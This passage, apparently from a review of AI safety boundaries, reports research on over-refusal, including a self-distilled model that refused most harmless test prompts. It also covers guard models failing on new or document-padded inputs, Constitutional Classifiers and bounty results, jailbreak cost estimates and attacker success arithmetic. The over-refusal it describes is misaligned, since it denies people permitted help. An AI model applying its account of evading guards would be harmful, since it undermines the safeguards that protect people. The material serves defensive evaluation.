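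The confusion rate does not measure how often rewording flips a refusal, and Anonto and colleagues don't report that figure. The score compares each refused prompt with five accepted neighbours, however distant, and rises as the two prompts in a pair look less alike to the model. Some high scores may therefore come from neighbours that were not really paraphrases. The refusal counts do limit how common flips could be. Mistral's 499 refusals can fall into at most 499 of the 2,000 groups of rewordings, so at most a quarter of the groups can contain both a refusal and an acceptance.

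Anonto and colleagues also conclude that Mistral's refusals were most confused on low-risk paraphrases and more coherent when the wording looked risky. The evidence for this is thin, because the high-risk group contained only about 18 refusals. Its confusion rate of 27.8% was also almost the same as the 27.3% in a low-risk group with the same closeness in meaning and a similar amount of rewording.

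Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, comes closer to measuring a flip rate. Gondil wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, worded each three ways, and sent them to four models. GPT-5.2 refused some wordings and answered others for 75 of the 300 requests. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did so for 32 to 38, and Llama 3.1 405B did so for 18. Chance may explain some of these mixed results, because a model can also respond differently to the same wording.

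Gondil reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60%, and infers that models are rarely close to evenly split between refusing and complying. The design makes this result nearly inevitable, because each request had three wordings and a model could refuse none, a third, two-thirds or all of them.

### Whether models can predict their own refusals

If a model could identify requests near its own refusal line, a developer could send those requests to a person. Gondil tested this by asking each model to predict whether it would refuse a request and rate its confidence, then giving it the same request in a new conversation. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

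| Actual behaviour across wordings | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently answered | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| Mostly answered | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Mostly refused | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Consistently refused | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
| All requests | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |

The figures for mixed requests are worse than they look. If a model answers two wordings out of three, always predicting that it will answer is right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Llama did about as well as this baseline or worse, and the Claude models did somewhat better.

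Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy for only some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence to 85% of its predictions and was right on 98.3% of those. Llama was right on only 76.3% of its most confident predictions, which is below its overall accuracy. GPT-5.2 made about 80% of its errors with full confidence, so a system that forwarded only the cases GPT-5.2 was unsure about would miss most of the model's errors.

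Gondil also found that the models refused only 0.3% of requests labelled "borderline" but 57% of those labelled "likely harmful". Because the models' line didn't match the labels, a tester who wants to examine a model near its own line can't just collect requests that people find borderline.

### Over-refusal inside the model

Pan and colleagues looked for the line in the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers a language model computes from a prompt before it writes anything. They compressed the hidden state at the end of each prompt to two dimensions and plotted it. Harmful prompts, plainly harmless prompts and prompts that provoke over-refusal formed separate clusters, and the over-refusal cluster often lay near the border between the other two.

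This weakly supports the idea that over-refusals happen near the line rather than being scattered. The prompts in the over-refusal cluster came from a test set designed to sound dangerous, so we would expect them to resemble harmful prompts. A two-dimensional plot also discards most of the information in a hidden state. The result still fits with the over-blocking by classifiers in *The Entanglement Wall*.

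The plots also suggest a way to find more such prompts with less computation. Pan and colleagues computed the direction from the harmful cluster to the over-refusal cluster, then ranked new candidates by how closely they followed it. They built a test of 8,400 prompts in seven languages from the highest-ranked ones. Earlier methods ran many models on a huge pool of candidates, and the models answered most of them. Like Google's search for ads near the line, the ranking would miss an isolated group of errors elsewhere.

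### Training on both sides of the line

Developers can correct a misplaced line with further training, but changes on one side tend to spread to the other. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, studied an assistant that should refuse to write political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. They used *self-distillation*, or training a model on its own outputs. They instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests, checked the refusals with a guard model, and then trained Qwen3-8B to give those refusals without the instruction.

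Some requests were hard to collect refusals for. With one attempt per request, 19.88% had no accepted refusal, and a simpler method would have dropped them from the training data. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20%. Training on the fuller set had these effects:

| | Before training | After training on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
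| Unsafe replies on three general safety tests | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 2.0% | 74.0% |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes the test as a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with unsafe prompts that resemble them. The trained model refused about 185 of the 250 safe prompts, up from five before training. Its training requests were all about politics, but it became much more likely to refuse requests on other subjects too. Its near-perfect score on general safety is weak evidence of better judgement, since a model that refuses everything gives no unsafe replies.

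López-Ávila and colleagues reduced the spillover by adding harmless requests to the training data. They applied a KL penalty only to these requests, to keep the model close to its original behaviour, and used ordinary training to push it towards refusing the harmful ones.

The most precise of these additions came from matched pairs. A generator turned each harmful request into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same subject. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data, then tested the model on 1,539 other pairs. Wrong refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and correct refusals fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model wrongly refused 443 fewer requests and wrongly answered 64 more.

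If harmful and harmless requests near the line were equally common, this would be a good trade unless answering a harmful request was more than about seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The trade looks attractive for an election assistant, because most people who ask about elections presumably want information, but it probably isn't attractive for questions about dangerous pathogens.

The harmless replies in the training data mattered too. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced replies from an outside dataset with verified replies from Qwen3-8B itself, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but unsafe replies increased slightly.

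These results cover one topic and mostly one model. The same generator produced both the training and test pairs, and the same guard model checked the training refusals and scored refusals in the tests. But the results agree with the PolicyShiftGuard experiments on images, in which training on matched pairs also sharpened the harm boundary.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) describes training a model to be as helpful as it can while keeping its output safe, instead of training it to either accept or refuse a request. The paper considers someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, who could be preparing a celebration or building explosives. OpenAI reports that the training improved both safety and helpfulness, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The model still needs a harm boundary, but the boundary is between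 safe and unsafe replies, so the model can respond to an ambiguous request without guessing the user's intent.

### Guard models on new prompts

Accuracy near the line on familiar kinds of request is a poor predictor of accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Here are five of the guards, with the percentage of prompts each judged correctly in each set and the percentage of all harmless prompts it allowed.

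| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 91.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 88.0 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 64.1 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 65.7 |

Young recommends judging guards by how well they generalise and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may suit deployments likely to face new attacks, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. I would not draw that conclusion from this table.

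About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that blocked everything would score 93% on the new set. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful prompts in the public set but only about a third in the new one. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half in both sets and also blocked a third of the harmless prompts. Its accuracy barely fell because it was already little better than guessing on the public set.

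Qwen3Guard's collapse is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on 145 prompts is only about eight points. Young suggests that the guard may have seen the public prompts during training and memorised them. But the new prompts were also harder. A typical public prompt asks outright for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, while one of the new ones comes from a supposed vendor who asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. The ten guards together got 97% of their verdicts on such business-framed prompts wrong.

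Some of the evidence suggests that memorisation is not the whole explanation, because public prompts were not always easy for the guards. Together, the guards misjudged 57% of a set of jailbreaks that had been public since 2022 and 2023, but only 9 to 28% of the prompts in each category of JailbreakBench, a standard public test. The labels may also explain part of the fall. One of Young's examples of a new prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question that many people would consider harmless.

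Young acknowledges that the data can't show whether memorisation or difficulty explains the gap. Testing this would require new prompts as blunt as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught those, difficulty would be the better explanation. Either way, a company choosing a guard could not have used the 91% score on public prompts to predict accuracy on requests with a professional cover story.

Two of the guards, Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, also failed by answering the prompt instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses respectively. Some of those answers contained the harmful material the guard was supposed to block.

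### Harmless documents that change the verdict

An input can become unfamiliar without becoming harder to judge. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) attached five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries, as a retrieval system would. The passages were harmless and left the query unchanged, so a safety filter's verdict should have stayed the same.

The five guards that She and colleagues tested changed their verdict on an average of 10.9% of the queries. About 72% of these flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 flipped on 24% of queries, and 90% of its flips were for the worse, so the share of harmful queries it missed rose by about 19 percentage points. When the guards judged chatbots' replies instead, they flipped in 8.4% of cases. The researchers checked 150 of those flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

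The guards flipped their verdicts on harmless queries about as often, in around 14% of cases, but only a third of those flips were for the worse. This suggests that encyclopedic text pushes guards towards a verdict of "safe". Loosening a guard's threshold has much the same effect, letting through more queries, both harmless and harmful.

One passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and even passages chosen at random caused many. She and her colleagues tried two simple remedies. Giving one model more time to reason reduced its flips by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the flips on queries were then for the worse.

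### Training guards on several formats

If changes of format cause errors, developers can add more formats to the training data. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) presented 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in up to five forms: a user's prompt, a chatbot's reply, a longer conversation, a log of an AI agent using tools, and a log of several agents working together. They trained a small guard model on these with two added objectives. One pulled the model's internal representations of the same case closer together across formats, and the other penalised confidence that its accuracy across formats did not justify.

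They tested the guard on agent logs in an unfamiliar layout and on two sets of cases where it had to apply a written policy. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

| Guard | Agent logs | Policies, PolicyGuardBench | Policies, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, the starting point | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Trained on the five formats, without the added objectives | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
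| AgentDoG-4B, a specialist in agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B, a specialist in policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

A specialist guard can do well on one kind of input and badly on another. PolicyGuard-4B had the best score on one policy test and the worst on agent logs. UniGuard gained an average of 45 points over its starting point, about 32 of them from training on more formats alone. It kept almost all of its accuracy on ordinary prompts and replies.

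The absolute scores are still modest. On a test in which half the cases were unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 67. UniGuard had also trained on agent logs, though not in the test's layout, so the formats were more familiar to it than to Qwen3Guard. Pham and colleagues do not claim robustness to new kinds of harm. Showing a guard the same theft in five formats helps it recognise theft in a sixth, but gives it no information about a harm missing from the original 1,000 cases.

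### Predicting a guard's mistakes

Another approach leaves the guard unchanged and tries to predict when it is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) describes a method for companies that cannot check verdicts by hand because their privacy rules forbid staff to read users' messages. A separate model receives the message and the guard's verdict and estimates whether the verdict is correct. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, Faulkner and colleagues tested the predictor on each of 13 datasets after building it with examples from the other 12.

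The best predictors of whether to trust a filter's verdict used GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples. For Granite Guardian 3.1, the predictor was right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for trusting every verdict. The figures were 79% and 68% for Qwen3Guard, and 83% and 69% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. These are averages, and the results varied widely between datasets. The best predictor for Qwen3Guard did better than trusting every verdict on only six of the 13.

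Much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better than a small guard at recognising harm. A guard has only two possible verdicts, so predicting that its verdict is wrong amounts to giving the opposite verdict. A predictor that is right 84% of the time is therefore also a guard with 84% accuracy. GPT-5.4 may also have been trained on some of these public datasets, in which case they were not entirely new to it.

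The predictions can still help a company decide which verdicts to act on. If it accepts a 15% error rate, the best predictors let it keep 37.5 to 52% of the guards' verdicts, and it needs another way to decide the rest. For cases where privacy rules hide the messages even from other models, Faulkner and colleagues replaced each message with a scrambled numerical fingerprint. This changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +3.1 points, so the strictest privacy setting loses most of the benefit.

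### One score for both kinds of error

A developer can raise a model's refusal score by making it refuse more, so a useful comparison of models has to count both the harmful requests they answer and the harmless ones they refuse. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a Safety Index that does this. The index is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests of the same type that it answers, with more weight on refusals. It combines five tests and covered 56 models at launch. One is based on FORTRESS, a Scale Labs test that measures the trade-off between misuse related to national security and over-refusal. Another, which Artificial Analysis built itself, checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques.

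A single score can't show which error a model makes. If a score gave refusing harmful requests twice the weight of answering harmless ones, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90, and so would a model that managed 90% on both. The first model lets through half as many harmful requests as the second but wrongly refuses twice as many harmless ones. A hospital and a novelist might reasonably choose different models, and they would need to see both rates to decide.

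The choice of harms also limits what a high score means. Artificial Analysis restricted the first version of the index to harms that almost everyone condemns, and left out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. This avoids penalising a model for disagreeing with a contested label, but the index would not detect a model that refuses too much or too little on political persuasion, which López-Ávila and colleagues studied.

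Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs openly downloadable models without separate safety classifiers, because a motivated person could run them that way too. A company that puts a guard model in front of an open model may get safer behaviour than the index measures, and any over-refusals the guard adds.

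## Users who search for gaps

An average error rate measures how often a system fails on ordinary traffic. A hostile user chooses requests that might get past the safeguards, and may need only one to work. Protection against such a user therefore depends much more on how much time, money and risk it takes to find a gap than on how rare the gap is in ordinary traffic.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

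1 − (1 − p)^n

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives current values of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan tests AI models, partly with attacks it collects in public contests. In its November 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one success, and 100 would have about a 76% chance. Halving p to 0.7% would only double the number of attempts needed for the same chance of success.

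In a Gray Swan contest that ended on 27 November 2026, attacks succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 230 tries on the most resistant model and six on the least resistant.

### Why attempts are not independent

Suppose that 2% of approaches work 70% of the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is again 1.4%. Someone who picks one approach at random and repeats it 100 times has a 2% chance of success, because the approach is probably useless. Someone who tries 100 different approaches once each has a 76% chance.

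Gray Swan's totals for 26 models suggest that skill matters too. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. If each person had made the average of more than 1,200 attempts, with the same independent chance of success each time, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 did. Some of the others probably gave up early, but a few skilled people may also account for many of the successes.

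Attackers also learn from replies. Cisco tested 15 proprietary models and found success rates of 2 to 65% with a single message, and 8 to 88% when the attacker could adapt over several messages. Attackers learn from each other too. NIST, the US standards agency, analysed a red-teaming competition, in which people attack a system to test it, and found families of attacks that often worked in other scenarios and on other models. Attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. One person's success can therefore raise p for everyone who hears about it.

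Account bans work in the defender's favour. Suppose each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) b)

With p at 1.4%, this gives:

| Chance that a failure leads to a ban | Chance of success before the ban | Accounts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 12% | 8 |
| 50% | 3% | 36 |

A user who is banned for searching for gaps needs a new account to continue. Bans therefore achieve little if opening an account takes a minute, and much more if it requires proof of identity. They have no effect on someone running an openly downloadable model at home.

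### Classifiers trained from a written constitution

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guard models that Anthropic designed to resist determined attackers, especially those looking for a *universal jailbreak*, which works on most harmful requests in a subject. Sharma and colleagues reason that a person without scientific training would need detailed help with many steps of a weapons project and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. If the project needed ten answers and each took a separate search, the attacker would need about 710 attempts on average at a success rate of p = 1.4% per attempt, whereas a universal jailbreak would take only one search to find.

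The developers build the classifiers in four steps:

1. They write a *constitution*, a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted.
2. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples without changing their meaning, and adds simulated attacks.
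4. Two classifiers learn from the results and from a pool of ordinary harmless text. One screens what the user sends. The other screens the reply as the model writes it.

An unfamiliar form can change how guard models classify even innocent inputs, and the third step deals with this weakness. The permitted categories limit over-refusal, much as matched harmless requests did for the election assistant that López-Ávila and colleagues trained.

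The output classifier has to act before a reply is finished, so it is trained to predict from every partial version of a reply whether the complete reply will be harmful. In use, it stops the reply as soon as its score passes a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody had got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. One report seemed to describe a success, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software fault that let text through after the classifier had flagged it.

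The prototype also refused a large number of harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version on chemical weapons alone. It blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. This later version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals on real traffic, so the best-known robustness result and the best-known refusal figure come from different systems.

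### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input screen with an *exchange classifier*, which reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. This increased the compute needed to run the safeguards by about 50%, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

The largest design change was to have a small classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In an intermediate version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the better one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the pair used about 43% as much compute as running the better one on everything. The final version uses *linear probes*, very small classifiers that reuse numbers the main model computes while writing its reply.

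| | 2025 prototype | 2025 practical version | January 2026 final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Over 3,000 hours by people | Automated attacks | Over 1,700 hours by people |
| Result | No universal jailbreak, ten questions | Over 95% of attacks blocked | No universal jailbreak, eight questions |
| Ordinary traffic | High refusals | 0.38 points more refusals | 0.05% of traffic flagged |
| Computing cost | High | 23.7% extra | Under 1/40 of the exchange classifier's |

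The two traffic figures measure slightly different things. The 0.38 points are an increase over the model's own refusals, while the 0.05% is everything the new classifiers flagged in a trial on real traffic, without blocking any of it. Per million requests, that is 3,800 extra refusals and 500 flags. The computing figures also have different baselines. If the exchange classifier needed one and a half times the 2025 figure of 23.7%, a fortieth of that would be about 1%, but the true figure depends on the size of the model being guarded.

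The evidence that the newer designs are harder to break is weaker than the evidence that they cost less to run. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design, five in 569,000 to the intermediate version, and two in 226,000 to the exchange classifier. If the exchange classifier were no harder to break than the older design, attackers would still find two or fewer vulnerabilities in that many queries about one time in five.

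In the bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got fully detailed answers to all the questions, for the intermediate version. Experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final version had the lowest rate of discoveries, and participants found no universal jailbreak for it either. But the experience with the intermediate version suggests that this result mainly shows what the participants in one programme could do in the time they had.

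### A few subjects in almost any wording

These classifiers aim for regional correctness. The region covers only a few kinds of weapon, but it has to include a very wide range of wording, including phrasings that no ordinary user would think of. Developers leave most other harms to cheaper methods, such as refusal training and account monitoring.

The narrow subject makes a low refusal rate possible. Blocking almost all of biology, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5, catches far more harmless requests. Even within cybersecurity, Anthropic lists which harms Fable 5's classifiers are designed to stop and which they are not.

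Attack times show where the region ends. Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes to break its safeguards on other harms. Such a model can look very secure in its developer's report and very insecure on social media, and both impressions can be accurate.

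The classifiers don't fully achieve regional correctness even inside the region. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that protection can be uneven within one category of misuse, and that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. It also reports universal jailbreaks in every system AISI had tested. So far, developers have made errors in the region hard to find.

### The price of a jailbreak

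The effort needed to find a gap has risen quickly for some systems. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first one's safeguards on biological misuse with a publicly known method. Breaking the second one's took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. Two systems can't establish a trend, and biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects. The comparison measured only whether the models complied, so it doesn't show that the answers were accurate or that a novice could have used them.

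Greater capability alone explains little of the improvement. AISI found that, across models in a public contest, scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them.

Later results show that determined attackers can still get past safeguards. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In February, AISI had announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes expert hours a less useful measure of how hard a system is to break, because a program can keep searching while the expert does something else. The number of attempts and the number of accounts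 lost to bans may then be better measures.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, estimates how many dollars it costs to find gaps. It ran the same automated attacks against four models in July 2026 for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
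|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every subject, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tried 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the success rate is below about three in 1,000 at 95% confidence, so an attacker would need at least 333 tries on average. A longer test with no successes would have produced a higher bound for the same model. The figure therefore doesn't reliably show how much better the two strongest models are, but the other two were clearly easy to break.

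The estimates also assume an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit and little skill. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and says that finding no universal jailbreak in its test does not certify a model as secure. OpenAI, Google and xAI have since released newer models.

If several models can give the same dangerous help, an attacker can use the one with the weakest defenses, so strengthening the best-defended model does little until the others match it. It does more when that model is the only one capable enough to help.

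Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, propose a way to judge whether safeguards are hard enough to evade. Developers estimate the effort evasion would take, then put that estimate into a model of how much the AI system would help people do harm. As a simple illustration, suppose half of the remaining attackers give up each hour. A safeguard that takes ten minutes to break would stop about 11% of them, and one that takes seven hours would stop more than 99%. But a well-funded group prepared to spend a month would get through either safeguard.

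The answer also depends on what a successful attacker gains. SecurityBrief UK describes a severity scale that Anthropic has proposed for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to public tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that takes a week to find and yields textbook material is much less serious than one that takes an afternoon and yields working attacks.

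### When harm depends on who asks

These problems all involve requests that the system should refuse no matter who sends them. But many harmful uses begin with requests that would be harmless from almost anyone else. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that misuse usually works this way. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the model would have to refuse to write any emails to reliably avoid writing phishing emails.

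h depends on the context as well as on the request x, but a filter that receives only x must treat everyone who sends it the same way. If a share q of those people would misuse the reply, the filter's error rate on x is at least the smaller of q and 1 − q, however much data it is trained on. For example, if one sender in 1,000 is a fraudster, answering everyone is wrong 0.1% of the time and refusing everyone is wrong 99.9% of the time. Refusing is the better policy only if helping one fraudster is more than 999 times as bad as turning away one honest person. That is clearly false for office emails but may well be true for some questions about pathogens.

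Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also think it is far easier to identify malicious accounts afterwards than to judge single requests, since an account may have sent hundreds of requests and an attack may reveal the purpose of those requests. They accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

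McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering already assesses systems in their context of use. Engineers assess a self-driving car, for instance, for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas people working on frontier AI usually consider the model apart from any application.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that sometimes it makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor say training and testing models is still useful. The dispute is over how many harms are exceptions.

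Biological weapons are the hardest case. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of what a bioterrorist would need to ask is general biology, and Anthropic's broad block on biology supports this. They also point out that the information is already on the internet, but this argument looks weaker than it did in 2024. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using only the internet. A feasible plan is still far from successful laboratory work, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the main obstacle.

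Current models also struggle to tell disguised hazardous biology requests from routine ones. xAI reports that its Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on both refusing disguised hazards and completing routine work in a test by the company LatchBio. The difficulty may reflect poor judgement as much as missing context.

### Advice that both sides can use

Perhaps a sufficiently capable AI system could avoid the problem by giving answers that help only people with good intentions. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove that this has limits. They model a defender and an attacker in a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. An AI system advises them but can't tell which of them is asking. They prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

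- The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the advice does not let the attacker work out his.
- Both sides can get the same advice and everything needed to interpret it.

The proof relies on either side's best strategy revealing a lot about the other's. Suppose a guard can watch either a gate or a warehouse each night. A burglary causes a loss of 1 at an unwatched gate, 3 at an unwatched warehouse, and nothing at a watched site. The guard does best by watching the warehouse on three nights in four, chosen at random, which keeps the average loss to 0.75 wherever the burglar goes. A burglar who learns this can solve a simple equation to find his own best plan, which is to choose the gate three times in four. In a large game, finding either strategy from scratch may be too hard for both sides, but deriving one from the other still only requires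 solving a set of linear equations. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve these equations and any other problem the defender can solve.

I think the theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because a guard who follows the advice never loses more than 0.75 a night on average, even if the burglar has read it too. In a zero-sum game, sharing the advice can therefore raise losses above that level only for defenders who never received it or didn't follow it. That is a serious problem when a weakness affects millions of people who will never ask an AI system about it, but a much smaller one when defenders can act first.

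The theorem also allows partial help. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. Without advice, the defender wins half the time. Full disclosure leaves this unchanged because the gains and losses cancel out. If the AI system reveals the situation only when that helps the defender, she wins three-quarters of the time. But this isn't possible in every game. If both players are looking for the same treasure, telling both where it is helps neither.

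The other option is to learn who is asking. A developer can vet users before giving them access. Bansal writes in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that Anthropic did this by reserving the full capabilities of Mythos 5, Fable 5's twin, for vetted defenders. A model can also ask follow-up questions that a real defender could answer easily. But attackers can lie, or behave well until they get the advice they want. Mattsson and colleagues conclude that the value of such checks depends on what the system can verify and how hard it is for an attacker to pass for a defender.

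## Agents that leave the tested region on their own

Hostile users search for inputs outside the region developers have tested. An AI agent can also reach such inputs without anyone leading it there, because its actions affect what it encounters next. One small mistake can put it in a situation unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another.

### How small errors add up

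Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse this problem for programs that learn to act by copying an expert. Suppose that a task lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner differs from the expert in a share ε of the situations the expert encounters. If J is the expected total cost of a task, π the learner's policy and π\* the expert's, then a result that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier gives

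J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

One factor of T appears because a longer task has more steps where a first mistake can happen, and the other because that mistake can spoil every step after it.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the extra loss can be as high as 10. Suppose a learner copies a driver who never leaves the middle of the lane. Once the learner drifts to one side, it has no relevant data and gets every remaining step wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is the sum of 1 − 0.999^t for t from 1 to 100, or about 4.9. A learner that recovered immediately from each mistake would average 0.1. For a task of 200 steps, the figures are about 18.8 and 0.2, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors of the learner that can't recover. Both learners would score 99.9% accuracy on recordings of the expert.

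### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's actions.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

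Now let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that it encounters itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.1% again, if the expert can undo any mistake within three steps, u is at most 3 and the extra cost is at most 0.3. If a wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, u can be 100 and the limit is again 10. DAgger therefore reduces the extra cost from the order of εT² to the order of εT only when mistakes are recoverable.

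A low ε is also harder to achieve on the learner's own situations than on the expert's. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one learner does nearly as well on its own situations as the best available policy does on all the situations collected. The proof assumes a well-behaved training objective, which large neural networks generally lack. If no available policy can copy the expert in all those situations, ε stays high.

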